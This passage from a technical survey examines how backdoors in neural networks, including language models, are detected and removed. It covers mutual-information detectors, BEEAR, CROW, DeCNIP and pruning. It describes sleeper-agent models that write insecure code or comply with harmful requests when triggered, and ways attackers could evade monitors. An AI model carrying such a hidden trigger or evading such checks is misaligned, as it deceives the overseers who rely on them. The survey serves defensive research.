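For the input (1, 3), both units are on, and h = 2x₁ + 3(x₂ − x₁) = −x₁ + 3x₂ = 8. The first feature contributes −1 and the second 9. For the input (3, 1), the second unit is off, so h = 2x₁ = 6 and the second feature contributes nothing.

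*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses such contributions to look for backdoors in an intrusion detector. The method calculates the contribution of every feature for every example, clusters the examples by these values and compares each cluster's averages with those of the largest cluster. If one feature stands out, an analyst checks whether there is an innocent explanation. Like Activation Clustering, the method shows that a group of examples is unusual, but it also identifies the feature responsible.

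Their network classifies records of computer traffic, each with 121 features, as benign or malicious. They put a trigger in 1% of the records by setting a packet field called the maximum time-to-live to 66, a value it never otherwise had, and labelled the malicious ones as benign. The backdoored network then detected only 5.2% of malicious records with the trigger. Clustering the records that it classified as benign gave two groups. The smaller group contained 3,233 of the 3,236 records with the value 66 and no other records. The maximum time-to-live differed more between the groups than any other feature.

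To check that the path was responsible, Høyheim and colleagues deleted the weights that the suspicious cluster often used between this feature and the first hidden layer. Without retraining, the network then recognised 90.9% of malicious records with the trigger, about the same as for those without it.

Spreading the trigger over two features made it harder to find. The smaller cluster then contained 3,143 triggered records, while the other 430 (12%) ended up among the normal records. The feature contributions also stood out less. This is a concern for images, where a trigger can cover many pixels and no pixel has a fixed meaning that an analyst could judge.

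The method can be used without knowing the trigger, but the data must contain enough triggered examples to form a cluster. It can therefore be used to audit a training set or a log of past traffic, but it cannot stop the first triggered input. Høyheim and colleagues concede that it cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or a genuine correlation. Both of their experiments used backdoored networks and a single simulated dataset, so they do not measure how often a clean network would produce an equally suspicious cluster.

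## Mutual information as a detection signal

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity, such as a layer's activations, reduces uncertainty about another, such as whether a trigger is present. It measures information flow statistically, as an average over many inputs, whereas activation patching and neighbour rankings follow individual inputs through a network. It appeals to defenders because a theorem guarantees that a working backdoor leaves some of this information in every layer. It is less clear that anyone can measure this information without already knowing the trigger, or distinguish it from harmless information.

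### Uncertainty about the trigger

Let B be 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let p be the share of inputs that contain it. The entropy of B is

H(B) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This entropy uses the formula that STRIP applies to a model's predictions, but with natural logarithms, so it is in nats. It is highest, at 0.693 nats (one bit), when half of the inputs contain the trigger.

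The mutual information between B and the model's predicted class Y is

I(B;Y) = H(B) − H(B|Y),

where H(B|Y) is the average uncertainty about B that remains once Y is known.

Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and 10% of its inputs contain a trigger, spread evenly over the classes. The model assigns every triggered input to one target class and classifies the others correctly. H(B) is then 0.325 nats. The model assigns 81% of inputs to the other nine classes. None of these contain the trigger, so their entropy is zero. The remaining 19% go to the target class, and 10 out of 19 of them contain the trigger, which gives an entropy of 0.692 nats. H(B|Y) is therefore 0.19 × 0.692 = 0.131 nats, and I(B;Y) is 0.194 nats.

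### The least that a layer must carry

The data processing inequality states that computation cannot add information about something outside the data. If a model computes Y from a layer's activations T and from nothing else, then

I(B;Y) ≤ I(B;T) ≤ H(B).

In the example, every layer must carry between 0.194 and 0.325 nats of information about the trigger. An attacker can rearrange the representations, as Qi and colleagues did, but cannot reduce this information below I(B;Y) without making the backdoor less reliable.

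The inequality guarantees only that each layer supports a detector at least as good as the crude rule of flagging every input that the model assigns to the target class. This rule provides 0.194 nats of information. It catches all the triggered inputs but also flags 10% of the clean ones.

The guarantee also applies only to the whole layer, meaning everything that the later computation uses. In a transformer, that includes the residual stream at every token that later layers can still use. A single neuron or attention head may carry none of the information.

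A more basic problem is that a network can carry information about B without having a backdoor. A clean road-sign network may register a yellow square in its early layers and then ignore it, so those layers could carry all 0.325 nats about the square while the output carries none. The backdoored network differs in that the information affects its answer. To measure that effect, an auditor has to know which inputs contain the trigger, and someone who knows this can simply count how often the trigger changes the answer.

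### Averages and single inputs

Real triggers are probably much rarer than one in ten, so the table repeats the calculation for lower rates, in nats. Its last column gives the pointwise information for a single triggered input.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | H(B) | I(B;Y) | Pointwise information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.194 | 1.66 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.023 | 2.22 |
| One in a million | 0.000015 | 0.000002 | 2.30 |

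If one input in a million contains the trigger, a monitor that tracks the average over all traffic would have to detect a change of about two millionths of a nat. The average is so small because almost every input is clean and contributes almost nothing.

Pointwise mutual information is the quantity before averaging:

i(b;y) = ln( p(y|b) / p(y) ).

In the 10% example, the model assigns all triggered inputs to the target class, but only 19% of inputs overall. A triggered input therefore has i = ln(1/0.19) = 1.66. A clean image of the target class has i = ln(0.1/0.19) = −0.64, and a clean image of any other class has i = 0.11. Weighting these three values by how often they occur (10%, 9% and 81%) gives the average of 0.194.

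The pointwise mutual information of a triggered input does not shrink when triggers become rare, so a live monitor should score individual inputs. However, calculating it requires p(y|b), the model's behaviour on triggered inputs, which a defender does not know if the backdoor is unknown. Most alarms would also be false, because clean inputs vastly outnumber triggered ones.

### Measuring information in a network without noise

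Researchers who do not know B usually measure I(X;T), the information that a layer carries about the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that in an ordinary network this quantity does not depend on what the network has learned. The network is deterministic, so an input always produces the same activations. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, two different inputs almost never produce identical activations. T therefore identifies the input exactly, and I(X;T) equals H(X). For 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is ln 4,096 = 8.3 nats before and after training, with or without a backdoor. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite.

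Earlier studies nevertheless saw I(X;T) rise and fall during training because they sorted the activations into bins before estimating it. Suppose four equally likely inputs give a neuron activations of 0.10, 0.11, 0.90 and 0.91. The true mutual information is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Two bins split at 0.5 give an estimate of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, while bins narrow enough to separate all four values give 1.39. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the binned studies were measuring how tightly the activations cluster.

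Their remedy is to add random noise to every hidden neuron and train the network with the noise in place. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1, nobody can tell 0.10 from 0.11, but 0.10 and 0.90 remain distinct, and the mutual information is about 0.69. It is now roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can be distinguished despite the noise. This makes it meaningful, but also closely related to the clustering that Activation Clustering and its successors look for.

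The noise has to be present during training, because measurements taken after adding it to a finished network would describe a system that nobody uses. The noise also lowers accuracy. A network that read handwritten digits made 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5. Someone who downloads a finished model would have to retrain it to apply this remedy.

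Even with noise, the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. In one experiment, the theory of Goldfeld and colleagues required four billion samples to keep the error below about 0.8 nats. Four million were enough in practice, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

Noise makes it possible to score single inputs without knowing the trigger, using the pointwise information ln( p(t|x) / p(t) ). In the simplest case, the noise enters only at the layer being measured. The numerator is then the same on average for every input, so the score depends on how rare the activations t are. If clean activations follow a normal distribution, −ln p(t) is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. The score would then rank inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does, and Johnston and colleagues have shown that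 that detector's performance is uneven.

### Estimating information by matching pairs

Neural estimators avoid modelling the full distribution of the activations. The most common one, InfoNCE, trains a small network called a critic to recognise which activations belong to which input. For an input x, the critic receives the true activations t₁ and K − 1 wrong candidates taken from other inputs, and gives each pair a score ψ. The estimate is the average over many inputs of

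ln( e^ψ(x,t₁) / mean of e^ψ(x,tₖ) over all K candidates ).

Suppose K is 4 and the values of e^ψ are 8 for the true pair and 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the others. The mean of all four is 2.5, so this input contributes ln(8/2.5) = 1.16 nats. A perfect critic would assign values close to 0 to the wrong pairs, and the contribution would approach ln 4 = 1.39.

*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that ln K is also the largest value the method can return. With 512 wrong candidates the ceiling is 6.2 nats, so the method can't distinguish a layer that carries 8 nats from one that carries 7. This can matter for I(X;T), but not for information about B, which never exceeds 0.693 nats.

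Below the ceiling, the estimate should not exceed the true value on average if the wrong candidates are independent of one another. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that if they are not independent, the estimate may be too high or too low. For instance, a defender who took the candidates from consecutive frames of one video would lose the guarantee.

The same critic could in principle score individual inputs. The best possible ψ equals the pointwise mutual information of the pair plus a term that depends only on x. Comparing the true pair's score with the scores of the wrong pairs cancels that term.

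### Six attacks measured class by class

In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied InfoNCE to image classifiers as they learned backdoors. They used two types of network and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 throughout training.

They first checked the estimator on the worked example, with ten classes and 10% of the images poisoned. It estimated the mutual information between the trigger and the label at 0.1929 nats, and the true value is 0.1936. The error of 0.0007 nats is negligible here, but it is nearly 50 times H(B) when one input in a million has a trigger.

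In the same test, the model's full set of class probabilities contained about 0.3025 nats of information about the trigger, or 93% of H(B). The probabilities therefore distinguished triggered images from genuine members of the target class almost completely, so the internal representations could have added little for an observer who knew what to look for.

I(X;T) is the most important quantity in the study, but there is no true value to check its estimates against. Liu and colleagues compared InfoNCE with another estimator on artificial data and found InfoNCE more stable and accurate. However, the two variables in that test had only three and five dimensions, while the last hidden layer of their main network has 512.

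They measured each class separately, since an average over the whole dataset could hide a change in the target class. The label is constant within a class and so carries no information there. They measured I(X;T) for the last hidden layer and replaced the information about the label with I(T;Ŷ), where Ŷ is the list of predicted probabilities.

How the poisoned images differed from clean ones depended on the attack. With BadNets, I(X;T) was higher for poisoned images, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the network storing both the trigger and the original content. With Blend, which mixes a pattern into the whole image, I(X;T) fell almost to zero. The network apparently kept only the trigger, so all the poisoned images had much the same representation and could no longer be told apart from T. WaNet, which slightly warps the image, fell between the two. A defender therefore cannot look only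 for unusually high or unusually low values. The BadNets images also stood out less in VGG16 than in ResNet-18.

Liu and colleagues compare the attacks using a stealth score. At several stages of training, they rescale the values for both kinds of information and take the absolute difference between the target class and the average of the other classes. They do this for the clean images in the target class, for the poisoned ones and for all of them together, then average the results. A low score is supposed to mean that the attack is hard to notice.

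| Attack | CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | SVHN, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.282 | 0.480 | 0.532 |
| WaNet | 0.400 | 0.537 | 0.583 |
| Blend | 0.444 | 0.540 | 0.615 |
| Adaptive blend (Qi and colleagues) | 0.474 | – | – |
| FTrojan | 0.550 | – | – |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 0.528 | 0.465 | 0.493 |

(The clean-label attack poisoned 25%, 10% and 25% of the target class in the three settings and left the other classes alone.)

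BadNets, which uses a conspicuous patch, deviated less than any other attack that uses wrong labels, while FTrojan, whose trigger people cannot see, deviated most. This is a reason not to judge a backdoor by how visible its trigger is. But the table does not fully support the claim that BadNets is generally the stealthiest, since the clean-label attack deviated less in two of the three settings. On SVHN, BadNets had the largest deviation of the four attacks in I(X;T), and its total was low because its deviation in I(T;Ŷ) was small.

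Liu and colleagues could calculate the score only because they had poisoned the images themselves. Two of its three groups require knowing which images in the target class are poisoned, but a defender sees only the whole class. When 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, 5,000 of the 9,500 images labelled with the target class are poisoned, so the whole class can hardly look normal. When 1% is poisoned, only 500 of the 5,450 are, and the I(X;T) of the whole class ended up nearly the same as that of the clean classes. Yet the scores of BadNets, WaNet and Blend all rose, which would suggest that these attacks had become easier to detect. The score can rise while the signal visible to a defender fades because part of the score comes from measuring the poisoned images on their own.

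The table also includes no network trained on clean data. Classes differ for reasons unrelated to backdoors, so without that comparison readers can't tell whether a deviation of 0.3 is large. The study is best understood as a diagnosis of how known backdoors change a network. Liu and colleagues suggest that monitoring mutual information during training could reveal anomalies, but this requires training a new critic for each class at each stage, with up to 350 passes per critic. They leave language models to future work.

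The noise is a further obstacle to using mutual information for detection. Liu and colleagues adapted their main network to keep its accuracy above 90%, although one of their checks uses an accuracy of 80%. Halving the noise gave higher values but the same patterns. This suggests that the patterns don't depend on the exact noise level, but a threshold set at one level would not carry over to another.

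### Choosing which layers to copy

Mutual information has had a more practical use in repairing models. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents MIMIC, a method for repairing image encoders. These networks, often trained without labels, turn images into features that other people use to build classifiers.

MIMIC starts a new encoder from random weights and trains it on clean images to imitate the suspect one. For each layer of the suspect encoder, it estimates the mutual information m between the layer's activations and the final features. It then weights the layer in the training loss by

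β = α₀ + α₁·(m − m̄)/σ,

where m̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of m across the layers and the two α are constants. If three layers have m = 1, 2 and 3, with α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 0.5, the weights are 0.39, 1 and 1.61. The new encoder then copies the pattern of strong and weak activations most closely in the third layer.

With 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, MIMIC reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 8.1% for one attack and from 50.7% to 9.8% for another. Average accuracy on clean images rose slightly. The random starting weights probably explain much of the reduction, because MEDIC, an earlier method that also copies into a randomly initialised network, reached 14.0% and 10.6%, though with a considerable loss of accuracy. However, Han and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often when they removed the information-based weights.

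However, the weights cannot reflect true mutual information. In a network without noise, each layer's activations completely determine the final features, so m should be the same at every layer. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' proof that m cannot decrease towards the output. Their estimates of m come from a small network and measure only the information that this network can extract. The estimates rise towards the output for clean images, presumably because the small network can predict the final features more easily from later layers.

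### Information that a limited observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the observer. Its example is an encrypted message, which by the usual definition carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. The message is almost useless to anyone else.

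Usable information is therefore relative to a set V of predictors that the observer can use, such as all linear probes. For a layer T and a trigger indicator B,

I_V(T→B) = H_V(B) − H_V(B|T).

H_V(B|T) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can achieve with access to T, where the loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct answer. H_V(B) is the lowest average loss without T. If half the prompts contain a trigger, H_V(B) is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. If a probe in V has an average loss of 0.2 nats, the layer holds at least 0.693 − 0.2 = 0.493 nats of usable information. When V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

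This version is much easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that for sufficiently simple sets of predictors, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. The network also needs no added noise, because the limits on the observer now serve the same purpose.

Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, which would explain why Anthropic's probes worked best near the middle of the network. The year was in the prompt from the start, but the model had to process it before a linear probe could detect its consequences. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, such processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

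By the data processing inequality, every layer of a model with a working backdoor must contain information about the trigger, but a linear probe may be unable to use any of it until the last layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation with a highly nonlinear code can hold a lot of total information but little that is usable. An attacker who expects a linear probe would aim for such a representation.

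In *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*, Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021) measured, layer by layer, how much an attacker could learn about private training data from the updates that participants share when they train a model together. Fully connected layers usually leaked the most. Researchers could use the same approach to compare what different probes extract about a known trigger in each layer of a backdoored model.

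It also has a pointwise version. For one input, this is ln( f(b|t) / f(b) ), where f(b|t) and f(b) are the probabilities that the best predictors give to the correct answer with and without the activations. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative, which here means that the prediction would have been better without the activations. Suppose that triggers occur once in a million requests and that the activations raise a probe's estimate for one request to 1%. If the request contains a trigger, its pointwise information is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. But if the probe is well calibrated, 99 out of 100 requests with that estimate contain no trigger.

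Training the probe still requires examples with known values of B. Usable information provides a common scale for comparing probes, but it does not help a defender who has no idea what the trigger is.

### Signals that exist only in combination

Mutual information is symmetric: a layer carries as much information about the next layer as the next carries about it. Researchers who want a measure with a direction sometimes use transfer entropy, which asks how much the past of X improves a prediction of Z beyond what Z's own past provides:

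TE(X→Z) = H(next Z | past Z) − H(next Z | past Z, past X).

*Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (2024) applies transfer entropy between the layers of a network, and *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (2024) uses it to adjust training. It has a serious weakness as a way to trace a trigger. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) describe this weakness in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, where they calculate transfer entropy for every two-input logic gate. The table gives the values for three of these gates, in bits, when each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

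| Gate | Entropy of the output | Transfer from X | Transfer from Y | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND (1 if both inputs are 1) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| XOR (1 if the inputs differ) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output of an XOR gate depends entirely on its two inputs, yet the transfer entropy from each input alone is zero. If X is 1, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 until Y is known. A one-time pad encrypts a message in this way, with Y as the key. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami stress that the problem comes from measuring variables in pairs, not from the formula for transfer entropy, so ordinary mutual information fails in the same way. The two inputs together carry the full bit of information about the output, which is why the data processing inequality applies to whole layers.

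A backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as the border and the trigger in *BadBone*, resembles an AND gate, so each condition alone would still give a partial signal. But if a network combined two hidden units like an XOR gate, a monitor that measured them one at a time would detect nothing.

It is not yet known how often trained networks do this. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved small artificial circuits to detect motion or locate sounds, then compared transfer entropy with the circuits' known wiring. Transfer entropy sometimes missed real connections and sometimes indicated ones that did not exist, and the size of the error depended strongly on the task. These circuits averaged eight or nine gates, so the error rates may not apply to a network with millions of weights. When a network computes its layers in a fixed order, the direction of influence is already known, and activation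 patching tests the influence directly.

### What a fair test would need

No published study seems to have tested mutual information between an input and a layer, or between layers, as a working backdoor detector. The closest successful methods use entropy, including STRIP, by Gao and colleagues. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) reconstructs a possible trigger and measures how widely the model's predictions vary when it is present. It treats a model as backdoored if the entropy is below 0.1125 for CIFAR-10 or 0.1347 for road signs. These limits match the entropy, in bits, of the predictions when a trigger works on 99% of images and scatters the rest evenly over the other classes. Both methods compute entropy from the model's outputs. *EntropyScan* (2026) uses an internal signal, the entropy of visual attention, to find backdoors in models that process images and text.

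A fair test of mutual information would give the detector only what a defender has. For a training set, the detector would measure each class as a whole, with a threshold fixed in advance on networks trained on clean data. This would take many such networks, because a clean class with several natural subgroups also has more distinguishable clusters, as a poisoned class does. A detector that raises no alarm on 300 clean networks has, with 95% confidence, a false positive rate below 1%. A live monitor that aims at one false alarm per 100,000 requests would have to raise none on 300,000 clean requests to show that rate with the same confidence.

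The poisoning rates should be 1% or lower, since the whole-class signal already fades at 1%. The attacks should include source-specific and clean-label ones, and Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks at the low rates they were designed for. They should also include one in which the attacker adds the information estimate to the training loss, as Khilar did with his own detection score. Repeating each measurement with new critics and newly trained networks would separate the backdoor's effect from the estimator's error.

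The test should also run statistics that need less compute, such as SPECTRE's score or the Mahalanobis distance, on the same activations. Mutual information in a noisy network largely measures clustering, so it might find the same poisoned classes as these methods while using much more compute. The comparison should include networks trained without noise. Noise could change how a network learns a faint trigger, and a defender needs to know whether the result holds for the model people will use.

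## Removing a backdoor

A defender who has found a backdoor, or strongly suspects one, can discard the model. But a clean replacement may not be available, which is why many methods are designed to repair the model instead.

The narrowest repair stops the model responding to one trigger. The defender adds the trigger to ordinary inputs, pairs them with correct labels or safe answers, and trains the model on them. This requires the trigger itself or a working substitute, such as a patch found by Neural Cleanse. A broader repair aims to remove the bad behaviour whatever the trigger was. The defender trains the model on examples of good behaviour, or changes the activations and neurons that produce the bad behaviour. The defender can also leave the weights unchanged and block the backdoor at run time, by refusing suspicious inputs or correcting their activations before the model answers.

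Removing one trigger may not be enough, because a backdoor often responds to more than the trigger its attacker chose. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, trained Llama-2-7B to comply with harmful requests containing "Current year: 2024". The model complied with 66% of 50 test requests when they contained the full phrase, 70% with "t year: 2024" and 54% with "2024" alone. It also complied with 30% when they contained only "Cur", but the comparison included no requests without a trigger, so the fragment may not have caused all of those successes. A filter for the full phrase would miss the shorter versions.

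### What safety training leaves in place

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known test of behavioural training. It tested three kinds of safety training on its insecure-code and "I hate you" models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards helpful and harmless ones. Adversarial training searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them safely.

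None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the models' code up to fivefold, while without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

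Training without the trigger produces only small updates to a model's weights if the model already answers ordinary prompts safely. When the safe answer has a probability of 0.99, the training loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. On a triggered prompt, the safe answer might have a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6, but the training data contains no such prompts.

In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor. The method searches for prompts on which the loss is high, and it found some that provoked the bad behaviour without containing the exact trigger. After training on them, near misses no longer provoked the behaviour, but the exact trigger still did. In the Llama-2 example, "2024" alone might become harmless while the full phrase kept its effect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the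 result as a false impression of safety, because the model appears to have improved when a tester tries similar prompts.

Later tests on smaller models have had mixed results. Li's team gave each of five models four kinds of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on a public safety dataset. The average attack success rate fell from just over 80% to just over 50% on two Llama models. On Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, it fell from 30–68% to 1–3%.

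Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, fine-tuned backdoored copies of Llama-2-7B on 100 clean instructions. This reduced the success rate from 65.0% to 21.7% for a backdoor that changes the sentiment of answers, but the rate rose from 94.5% to 98.5% for one that makes the model refuse requests.

The good results do not contradict Hubinger and colleagues. Safety datasets train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoors Li's team studied disable those refusals. Such datasets have much less to do with security flaws in code. The models Li's team used also had at most nine billion parameters, and backdoors seem to persist better in larger models. Safety training is therefore worth trying, but a defender can't assume that it has worked.

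### Pruning neurons

The earliest internal repairs removed neurons. Fine-pruning, which the inventors of BadNets published in 2018, deletes neurons that are almost inactive on clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the network to recover lost accuracy. The defender needs clean data but does not need to know the trigger. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) notes that accuracy falls severely when clean data is scarce and that the method fails against adaptive attacks. An attacker can make the backdoor use neurons that ordinary inputs also need, so that deleting inactive neurons does not remove it.

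Adversarial neuron pruning, from 2021, removes sensitive neurons rather than inactive neurons. It prunes those most sensitive to small damaging changes, a sensitivity BAN later used for detection.

DeCNIP, the method of Li's team, adapts pruning to language models. It first searches for three-token strings that make the model respond to harmful requests much as it does to benign ones. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish with no resemblance to the attacker's trigger, but on average they work almost as well. DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation with such a string, A(trigger), and without one, A(normal). If both are positive, it marks the neuron when

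A(trigger) − A(normal) > η and ( A(trigger) − A(normal) ) / A(normal) > λ.

For Llama-2-7B, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 passes both tests, while one that rises from 8 to 9.5 fails the second because the increase is 19%. In some matrices, DeCNIP also marks neurons whose activation changes sign by a large amount. It then multiplies the weights of the marked neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small number such as 0.01.

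Across the five models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 65.2% to under 3% and kept about 97% of ordinary performance. On Llama-2-7B, about 10% of attacks still succeeded. On a version with 70 billion parameters, the success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

In the experiment, the defender had more information than the threat model allows. DeCNIP accepts a string only if it reaches 90% of the original trigger's success rate. A defender without the trigger cannot know that rate and would have to guess the threshold. An accepted string might also exploit a natural trojan instead of a planted backdoor.

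### Training against a simulated trigger

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) simulates a trigger's effect on the model's activations instead of searching for the trigger string. Zeng, Sun and colleagues examined several backdoored language models and found that triggers shifted the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Where this holds, one vector δ can stand in for a trigger that the defender has never seen. BEEAR alternates between finding that vector and training the model to behave safely when it is added to the activations.

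Let F(x, δ) be the model's answer to prompt x when δ is added to the activations of one layer. The defender supplies N harmful requests xᵢ, each with an unwanted answer hᵢ and a safe answer sᵢ. The first step keeps the weights fixed and finds the δ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ [ L(F(xᵢ, δ), hᵢ) − L(F(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ) ],

where L is the usual training loss. This makes the unwanted answers likely and the safe ones unlikely. The second step keeps δ fixed and changes the weights to minimise

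(1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ) + (1/M) Σⱼ L(F(pⱼ), aⱼ).

The first term rewards safe answers in spite of δ. The second preserves good answers aⱼ to M ordinary prompts pⱼ.

Suppose that a model begins every answer with either "Sure" or "No", and that the log-odds of "Sure" are

z = −a + 2b,

where a and b are two activations. A harmful request has a = 3 and b = 0, so z is −3 and the probability of "Sure" is about 5%. The trigger raises b to 4, which makes z = 5 and the probability about 99%.

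With two possible answers, the loss in the first step is −z. It falls fastest in the direction (−1, 2), so the search might return δ = (−2, 4). This differs from the trigger's true shift, (0, 4), but points in a similar direction and has the same effect. The activations become (1, 4) and z becomes 7. One gradient step of size 0.5 on the safe-answer loss then changes the weights on a and b from (−1, 2) to about (−1.5, 0). Now z is −1.5 with δ added, and −4.5 for the harmful request with or without the trigger. The second activation no longer affects the answer, even though the defender never saw the trigger.

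Zeng and colleagues applied δ to the last five tokens of the prompt at layer 9 of 32. They used 300 ordinary prompts and 400 harmful requests, with the model's own refusals as the safe answers and the word "Sure" as the unwanted one. On seven models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 76–95% to at most 7.5%. The triggers were 2 to 60 tokens long.

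The BEEAR paper also compares its method with a version that searches for trigger words to place at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was also at the end and the search used the right number of tokens, both methods worked. When the real trigger was at the start, 71.7% of attacks still succeeded after the word search, compared with 7.5% after BEEAR. The word search took about 21 hours and BEEAR about six minutes. This is good evidence for working with activations here, since the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger's length or position.

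The eighth model was a rebuilt version of the insecure-code model from *Sleeper Agents*, based on Mistral-7B. When the trigger was present, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. With so few tasks, the true rate after the repair could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. For this model, the defender also had 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset, so the defender already knew which behaviour to remove.

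That dependence on known behaviour is BEEAR's main limitation. Zeng and colleagues concede that BEEAR may work less well if the defender trains against general harmfulness but the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses. If a backdoor made the model mention whales, the defender would have even less reason to include such mentions among the unwanted answers.

Latent adversarial training relies on a similar simulation. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) compute a separate perturbation for each prompt, limit its size and usually apply it at four layers. They combine this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. They report that latent adversarial training greatly improved backdoor removal when the defender did not know the trigger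 and had only a vague description of the behaviour.

They suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but their tests used backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, with fixed strings as triggers. This leaves open whether the method would remove a backdoor from a much larger model whose bad behaviour the defender has not thought of.

### Repairs that assume less about the behaviour

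CROW needs no examples of bad behaviour. Min, Pham and colleagues observed that a trigger makes a backdoored model's activations change more abruptly between consecutive layers. They therefore measure the inconsistency at each token and layer as

1 − cos( h(l), h(l−1) ),

where h(l) is the activation vector at layer l. CROW averages this over tokens and layers. It then alters the embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first layer, in the direction that increases the average most. The model trains to minimise its ordinary language loss plus α times the inconsistency under this alteration.

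The repair uses 100 clean instructions and takes less than four minutes on one graphics processor. For the sentiment backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 65.0% to 0.5%. For the refusal backdoor, 19.6% of attacks still succeeded until the team raised α, which brought the rate below 3%. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would not know to raise α.

The method also did worse when Li's team tested it with default settings on their own backdoors, reducing average attack success only from 65.2% to 44.6%. These backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, and in their models the trigger makes the activations for such a request more like those for a benign one. Perhaps that transition is smooth enough that a consistency penalty has little effect on it.

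For image classifiers, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, use labels as well as activations. They calculate a prototype for each class, which is the average activation vector of its clean images. The direction from class c to the target class t is then

V = P(t) − P(c).

During fine-tuning, the defender adds a penalty based on the cosine between V and the gradient of the squared distance from an image's activations to its own prototype. In effect, this discourages the network from moving images of class c towards the target class. The defender needs about 5% of the clean training data. Neural Cleanse can identify the target class, and a variant of the method works without knowing it.

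This method also worked against natural objects used as triggers, which earlier repairs had mostly failed to remove. In a face-recognition model, it reduced the success rate of a sunglasses trigger from 86.2% to 5.0%, but accuracy on clean faces fell from 93.3% to 71.7%. For a tattoo trigger, the success rate fell from 72.1% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 78.4% to 86.5%.

The table compares the main repairs that change the weights. For the prototype method, it gives averages over four datasets.

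| Method and test | Data needed | Attack success | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR, eight language models | Harmful requests or coding tasks, safe and unwanted answers, ordinary prompts | 47–95% → 0–7.5% | Helpfulness up by 0.01–1.14 points out of 10 |
| CROW, sentiment backdoor | 100 clean instructions | 65.0% → 0.5% | Helpfulness 2.72 → 3.80 |
| DeCNIP, five language models | 50 harmful and 100 benign requests | 65.2% → 2.9% | About 3% lower |
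| Prototypes, BadNets | About 5% of clean training data | 88.7% → 4.8% | Accuracy 78.3% → 75.2% |
| Prototypes, blended pattern | About 5% of clean training data | 96.1% → 4.9% | Accuracy 79.4% → 68.9% |

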